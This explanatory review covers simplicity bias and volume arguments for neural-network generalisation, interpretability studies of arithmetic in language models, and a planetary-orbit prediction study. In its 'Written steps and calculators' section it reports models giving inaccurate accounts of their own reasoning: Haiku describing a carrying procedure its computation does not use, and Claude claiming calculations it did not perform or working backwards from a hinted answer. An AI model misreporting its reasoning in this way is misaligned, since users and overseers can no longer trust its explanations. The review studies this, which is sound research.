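Studies with more data have been more favourable to the volume hypothesis. Yang and colleagues (2026), as described by Pakman and colleagues, estimated volumes with a method from molecular simulation. In many of their models, the most common networks with a low training loss performed at least as well as carefully trained ones, though in one case this advantage disappeared in wide enough networks. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how volumes change with the amount of data. Some solutions that generalise well occupy such small regions that training is unlikely to find them, but with more data these regions become large relative to the others.

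### Boolean functions of seven inputs

Guess-and-check could not generalise if random weights were equally likely to give any function. A function from seven bits to one bit has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If the training set contains 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit it, one for each possible pattern of answers on the other 64. Choosing among these functions with equal probability therefore predicts the other answers no better than guessing.

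In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found that random weights are far from giving every function an equal chance. The probability P(f) of drawing a function f has an upper limit of roughly

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and K(f) measures the complexity of the function's 128 answers written in a row. They used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as one reads along the row. It is very low for a function that always answers 0 and high for a typical random function.

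Simple functions are more likely because more settings of the weights compute them. Suppose a network has 100 units in each layer, and five per layer are enough to compute some function. Each of the five needs specific values for its 100 incoming weights, most of which must be zero to block signals from the other units. That fixes 500 weights per layer and leaves the other 9,500 free. A function that needs 20 units per layer fixes 2,000 weights per layer. If each weight can take q values, this construction gives the first function a probability of about 1/q⁵⁰⁰ per layer and the second about 1/q²⁰⁰⁰.

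Even with a bias toward simple functions, random weights can mostly give complex ones, because the number of functions doubles with every additional bit of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, drew random weights 100 million times for networks with ten layers of 40 units. With small weights, the bias nearly cancelled the growth in the number of functions, so each level of complexity was about equally likely. With weights eight times as large, each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but most draws gave complex functions.

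Both kinds of network were then trained on 64 inputs and tested on the rest. The networks with small starting weights did much better on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A strong preference for simple functions is therefore not enough for good test results if, as complexity increases, the number of functions grows faster than the preference for each one falls.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD would find, using

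P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m.

Here P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, ε(K) is the error rate of the most accurate functions of that complexity, and m is the number of training examples. The second factor is the chance that such a function fits all m examples, which is about 0.1% for an error rate of 10% and 64 examples. The formula doesn't involve gradients, but its predictions matched SGD's results well across several targets and training-set sizes.

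This is the best evidence that training can behave like random sampling. But Mingard and colleagues recorded each function as soon as the network fitted its training set, before later biases, such as the slow movement towards a larger margin, could act. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, which may partly explain why their conclusions differ.

The formula for P(f) also gives only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. Parity is probably one such function. Its answers begin 0110 1001, and each doubling of the list adds a copy with the 0s and 1s swapped, so its Lempel-Ziv complexity is low. But flipping any input bit changes parity's answer, and most random networks probably aren't that sensitive.

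### The architecture's part in what is simple

Changing the activation function can change which functions are likely. Mingard and colleagues used tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1. With large weights, a tanh unit is almost a switch, so a small change in the input can flip some units in the first layer and more in each later layer, which makes the network's function complex. With ReLUs, the scale of the weights made almost no difference, and the bias towards simple functions remained strong.

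On real images, larger starting weights and extra layers likewise led tanh networks to generalise worse. Drawing larger weights at random also gave more complex functions. But larger starting weights change the path of training too, so these results alone can't separate that effect from the effect of favouring more complex functions.

Teney and colleagues (2024), whose work Pakman and colleagues summarise, found that random networks of a given design tend to compute functions of a characteristic complexity, often but not always low. The trained networks in the earlier cases provide similar evidence. An LSTM extended parity to longer strings when a transformer could not, and units that square their input remove the advantage of single bits over pairs. By contrast, changing the learning rule for modular addition never produced a different general algorithm.

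### What is proved about random weights

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved that guess-and-check generalises when random weights have a reasonable chance p of computing the target function. The number of examples it needs is proportional to log(1/p).

Suppose p is one in a billion. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 250 random examples with probability 0.9²⁵⁰, or about 4 in a trillion. Even if all the other functions were wrong this often, networks that compute the target would outnumber wrong ones that fit by more than 200 to one. Guess-and-check would need up to a billion guesses but only a few hundred examples.

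That proof requires weights with a limited set of possible values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to weights that can take any value in a range. Their network has width W and depth D, and a smaller network with width w and depth d can already explain the data. With n examples, the share of new inputs that a random fitting network gets wrong is, with high probability, at most about

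w · d · W · D / n,

apart from logarithmic factors. For w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 150,000, while the network has about 10 million weights. Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error is about W · ε, which says nothing for this network unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) found that width has the opposite effect in matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to match a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. For example, if the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (3, unknown), the simplest completion is 6, which makes the second row three times the first. A table whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank one.

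The width theorem covers networks with activation functions satisfying f(−x) = −f(x), including tanh and purely linear networks. As the width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than chance at predicting what was not measured, whereas gradient descent can still generalise. In a very wide linear network with independent random weights, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum of many unrelated terms, so the entries become practically independent and knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others.

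The depth theorem covers linear networks with a rank-one target, where guess-and-check improves with depth. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, so it is close to rank one regardless of the data. Depth helps here because the target happens to be rank one too.

These theorems are compatible with those of Madhow and Wang, whose limit grows in proportion to W and so gives no guarantee when the network gets wider while the data stay the same. Experimental results on the effect of size also conflict.

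| Study of guess-and-check or random fitting weights | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, images, at most 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues, images, 30 to 600 examples | Slightly better in five of six comparisons | Better in three comparisons, worse in three |
| Alexander and colleagues, theorems on matrix factorisation | Falls to chance | Better |

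### The learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which makes the volume argument precise for a Bayesian learner. Such a learner gives every setting of the weights a probability, called the posterior, instead of choosing one setting. The posterior depends on how likely the setting was beforehand and how well it fits the data.

Let V(ε) be the volume of weights that are near some solution and have a loss within ε of the lowest possible. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means many nearby weights are almost as good as the solution. A reader's comment on beren's *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* describes the study of this scaling as the core of the theory.

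For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the correct output is always 0. On the input 1, the loss is (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is below 0.0001 is about 0.22, and λ = ½. If the loss were w₁² + w₂² instead, both weights would have to be near zero for the loss to be that low, so the area would be only 0.0003, and λ would be 1. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights, but it is often much smaller in networks because many different weights compute the same function.

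With n training examples, the posterior favours the region with the lowest value of

n · L + λ · ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. Among regions that fit the data equally well, the one with the smallest λ wins. Suppose one solution has a loss that is higher by 0.01 per example but a λ that is lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss costs 10 and the lower λ saves 34.5, so the posterior favours the less accurate solution. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 46, and it favours the more accurate one. The change comes at about 4,200 examples.

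Nobody has proved that gradient descent follows this rule. The posterior includes every good region, even those that no downhill path reaches from the starting weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) discuss several versions of the idea that relative volume largely determines which networks gradient descent produces. They call the strongest version unrealistic.

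Guess-and-check and gradient descent can give very different results on parity. Small networks can express parity, so the result of Buzaglo and colleagues implies that guess-and-check would generalise from a moderate number of examples, though it would need an astronomical number of guesses. In the setting of Shoshani and Shamir's theorem, the right weights have enough volume to dominate the posterior, but gradient descent doesn't find them.

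### When the shortcut is simpler

All these results on generalisation concern new inputs from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that is always right on those inputs counts as a success. If the shortcut is simpler than the intended algorithm, a bias towards simple functions makes the network more likely to learn the shortcut.

Suppose the probability of drawing a function halves with every extra bit of complexity, and the intended algorithm is ten bits more complex than the shortcut. If both fit every training example, guess-and-check finds the shortcut about 1,000 times as often, however many examples there are. If the shortcut is instead wrong on 10% of examples, its advantage disappears after about 66 training examples.

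Mingard and colleagues found that the bias toward simple functions can be too strong even without a deliberate shortcut. When they trained the networks with small starting weights on half of the 128 inputs, the function the networks found most often was usually simpler than the target. With large starting weights, it was usually more complex.

Volume can't explain every shortcut, though. Chou and Hoang's one-layer, one-head networks that followed the largest number's parity got the exceptions in their training data wrong. Guess-and-check would have rejected these networks because it keeps only weights that fit all the training data. Some networks of the same size learned the correct rule from balanced data, so the failure came from the path that training took.

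*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut, and proposes first training a small network to detect shortcuts. This makes sense for recognising objects in photographs, where a trivial rule is unlikely to be right, but it would be a poor guide for many of the tasks covered here. Parity and aⁿbⁿ have very short exact programs, so a preference against simple solutions could also rule out the intended algorithm.

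## Arithmetic inside large language models

Researchers trained nearly every network described so far on examples chosen for a single task. Large language models learn to add even though they are trained to predict the next token of general text, only a small part of which is sums, and nobody gives them an algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested Llama3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. It got 98.0% right without writing out any steps.

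A score like this could come from a general algorithm, from memorised answers or from something in between. To find out which, researchers change the activity inside a model while it works on a sum and see what happens to the answer.

### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers that each model treats as single tokens. Llama3-8B does this for numbers up to 1,000, so it receives 226 as one token and has to produce 158 as another.

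The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the output moved towards the second prompt's answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. To check that this circuit was enough, the researchers replaced the activity of each component outside it with that component's average. On a scale from 0 (every component averaged out) to 1 (the intact model), the circuit scored 0.96 for how strongly it favoured the right answer.

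About 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the 16 later layers were enough to produce the answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are equal. When the answer is 158, for example, many neurons each raise its score a little and together put it ahead, so no single neuron has to identify it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It is not simple memorisation, since about 500,000 additions have an answer below 1,000 and there are only 3,200 important neurons.

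To test whether the patterns matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons of several types that all applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

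Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, so a lack of applicable rules does not explain the errors. However, the matching neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score on the problems it got wrong. The rules formed gradually during training. They already accounted for most of Pythia's arithmetic at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good accuracy, and there was no sign that they had replaced a different method.

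An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern. That figure depends partly on the researchers' choices, because they listed the patterns after looking at the neurons and counted 60% overlap as a match. The score of 0.96 is for the whole circuit, so it doesn't measure how much the named patterns explain.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as well as Llama3.1-8B, and gave a more unified description. The models' internal activity for a number a is close to a weighted combination of a itself and the waves cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating the circles, as in the Clock procedure for modular addition.

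For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough on its own if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much more reliable.

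To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to the activity for each number and patched in the fit in place of the real activity. At the most effective layer of GPT-J, patching in the real activity raised the right answer's score by 8.34, and patching in the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix for the sum a + b also worked well at the last position. In GPT-J, 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

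The most important step is turning the helices for a and b into one for a + b. Layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J do this, but the researchers could not isolate how. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and the researchers acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods. The evidence is therefore stronger for how these models represent numbers than for how they add them.

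The two descriptions overlap. A neuron that takes input from the period-10 circle is active for sums with certain last digits, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a rule about remainders. They regard the waves as part of a wider set of features. The main disagreement is whether a model first forms a single representation of the sum that later layers use, or whether separate rules combine only in the output scores.

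### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds numbers. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the feed-forward layers using 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable pattern. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced which others.

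On 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.

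Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. This method needs no separate carry from 6 + 9, because the estimate already includes it. It gives the right answer whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would be off by 6 and would give 85.

In a companion study, the same team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model's output became 98. This changed the last digit but not the tens digit, as one would expect if the paths are largely separate.

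The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 + 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Memorising the citation alone would not explain this particular error.

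There is no figure for addition in Haiku comparable to the 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues report. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they present are successes. The second network also reproduces the original imperfectly, so the interventions on Haiku itself are more important evidence.

### Does a set of heuristics count as an algorithm?

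Nikankin and colleagues argue that the rules they found do not amount to an algorithm. They contrast these rules with column addition, which works on numbers of any length. The rules sometimes fail to apply to problems that fit their pattern, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. If an algorithm has to be right on every input, a model that gets 98% of two-digit sums right has not implemented an algorithm for addition.

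A method made of many partial rules can still be exact. The neurons that McCracken and colleagues describe, for example, each cover only a block of numbers, but together they add perfectly modulo p. The two paths in Haiku also form a method that one can state in a sentence and prove correct under a clear condition. On this view, the model makes mistakes because the parts of its algorithm are noisy, not because it lacks an algorithm.

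The second answer is more convincing for two-digit sums, where swapping one intermediate value changes the output as the method predicts. But the method, which combines the sum's last digit with a rough estimate of its size, doesn't extend to long numbers. The estimate has to be accurate to within 5, and for two ten-digit numbers an estimate that accurate is almost the complete answer.

### Longer sums in a newer model

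In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model reads and writes each digit as a separate token, from left to right. For each digit of the answer, it needs the sum of the digits in that column and the carry from the columns to the right.

Wen and colleagues describe the carry with a continuous quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

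where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

The model's errors are mostly off by one and are concentrated where Φ is close to a whole number. This is consistent with the model estimating Φ with random noise and then rounding down. The best-fitting noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model should make errors about 16% of the time at Φ = 1.95, which is one standard deviation below 2, and almost never at Φ = 1.51, which is almost ten standard deviations below 2.

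The account also explains why long carry chains are hard. If the next four columns add up to 9, 9, 9 and 9, Φ is 0.9999 and there is no carry. If the last column adds up to 10 instead, Φ is exactly 1 and there is a carry. The two values of Φ differ by only 0.0001, and the noise is 500 times as large as that.

Simple classifiers applied to the model's last layer recovered the last digit of the column sum 98.6% of the time and the carry 96.8% of the time on balanced samples. Wen and colleagues used such predictions to correct inconsistent digits, which raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, supplying the true carry gave 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum gave 90.5%, so the carry is the weaker part of the calculation. As in Haiku, the model combines a nearly exact digit with an approximate size.

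The causal evidence is weaker than for Haiku. Wen and colleagues shifted last-layer activity along a direction associated with a higher carry, and the output changed to the next digit. By that layer the model has already computed most of its answer, so the test provides little evidence about how earlier layers computed the carry.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model may solve a problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared three Llama-3 models on arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. On multiplications with answers below 1,000, the 8-billion-weight model was right on 75.4% in symbols, 65.3% in words and 96.9% in code. It predicted the code's output without running the code. The smallest model was right on 21.0% in symbols and 73.3% in code.

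The most important neurons were largely the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Doing the same with an equal number of random neurons corrected almost none.

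They conclude that the failures come from wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. The experiment shows that the neurons have similar effects in every format. But the activity was copied from a successful run with the same numbers, and the neurons are in the layers where the answer appears, so copying it may only have supplied the finished answer. The experiment also doesn't explain why the circuit went wrong.

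*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) adds support for rotation, describing digit directions in the model that are structured as rotations. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. None of these studies traces arithmetic in the strongest models of late 2026, which may use other methods.

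### Written steps and calculators

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace of its computation showed no such procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learns to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do them internally without such help.

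When a model writes out the steps before the answer, it can use the carries it has already written instead of relying on noisy estimates of them, and each step involves only a few digits. Small transformers also add long numbers more reliably when the format makes carries easy to work out.

The steps a model writes down may not match the computation it performs. Anthropic found that when Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but Anthropic found no trace of that calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

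When a model uses a calculator or runs a short program, the arithmetic happens outside the network. The model only has to choose the right operation, copy the numbers correctly and report the result. An exact answer produced this way is evidence that the whole system is reliable, but not evidence about the circuits described above.

### Consistency across variants

Wording can matter as much as format. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rewording a maths problem, or adding statements that didn't change the calculation, could substantially lower a model's accuracy. They also cite a 2025 study in which accuracy varied noticeably between versions of the same problem. Newer models may be more consistent.

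Such scores do not reveal the mechanism. Suppose a test asks every question in five variants, and a model gets all five right for 86% of the questions. The model could have an independent 3% chance of error on each variant, or it could always fail on one variant of each of the remaining 14% of questions. A model with a perfect calculation method could also fail because it misread the wording, and a model using heuristics that cover all the variants would look perfectly consistent.

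### Planets without gravity

Even nearly perfect predictions may not show how a model computes them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in new orbits. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which they had used to generate the data.

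Vafa and colleagues tested this by training the model further on a small amount of data for a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A model that already computed forces should need few examples, but this model's force predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the predictions on five samples of solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different and meaningless formula for each sample, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. It did find Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

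The original task didn't require forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse, which a network can continue by fitting a curve to earlier positions. The test may also be somewhat too strict, because the force on a light planet depends on its mass, while its path barely does. But that can't explain why the distance was missing.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves and later asked them to reconstruct the board. The boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones, and legal moves were all the original training had required.

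Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the training set-up was to blame. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues instead gave the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

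The type of solution then depended on how many earlier positions the network could see. With a long history, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done. With a very short one, it developed representations of the force. Newton's law explains why a short history can be enough. For a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · (Δt)²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is relative to the sun. Two positions are too few to fit an arbitrary ellipse directly, but they are enough for this calculation. Both methods predict the orbits, and limiting the history made training find the one based on forces.

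The reply doesn't fully answer the original test. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, which makes the law simpler to learn. They also looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses it on a new task. A network could represent the force without using it on that task.
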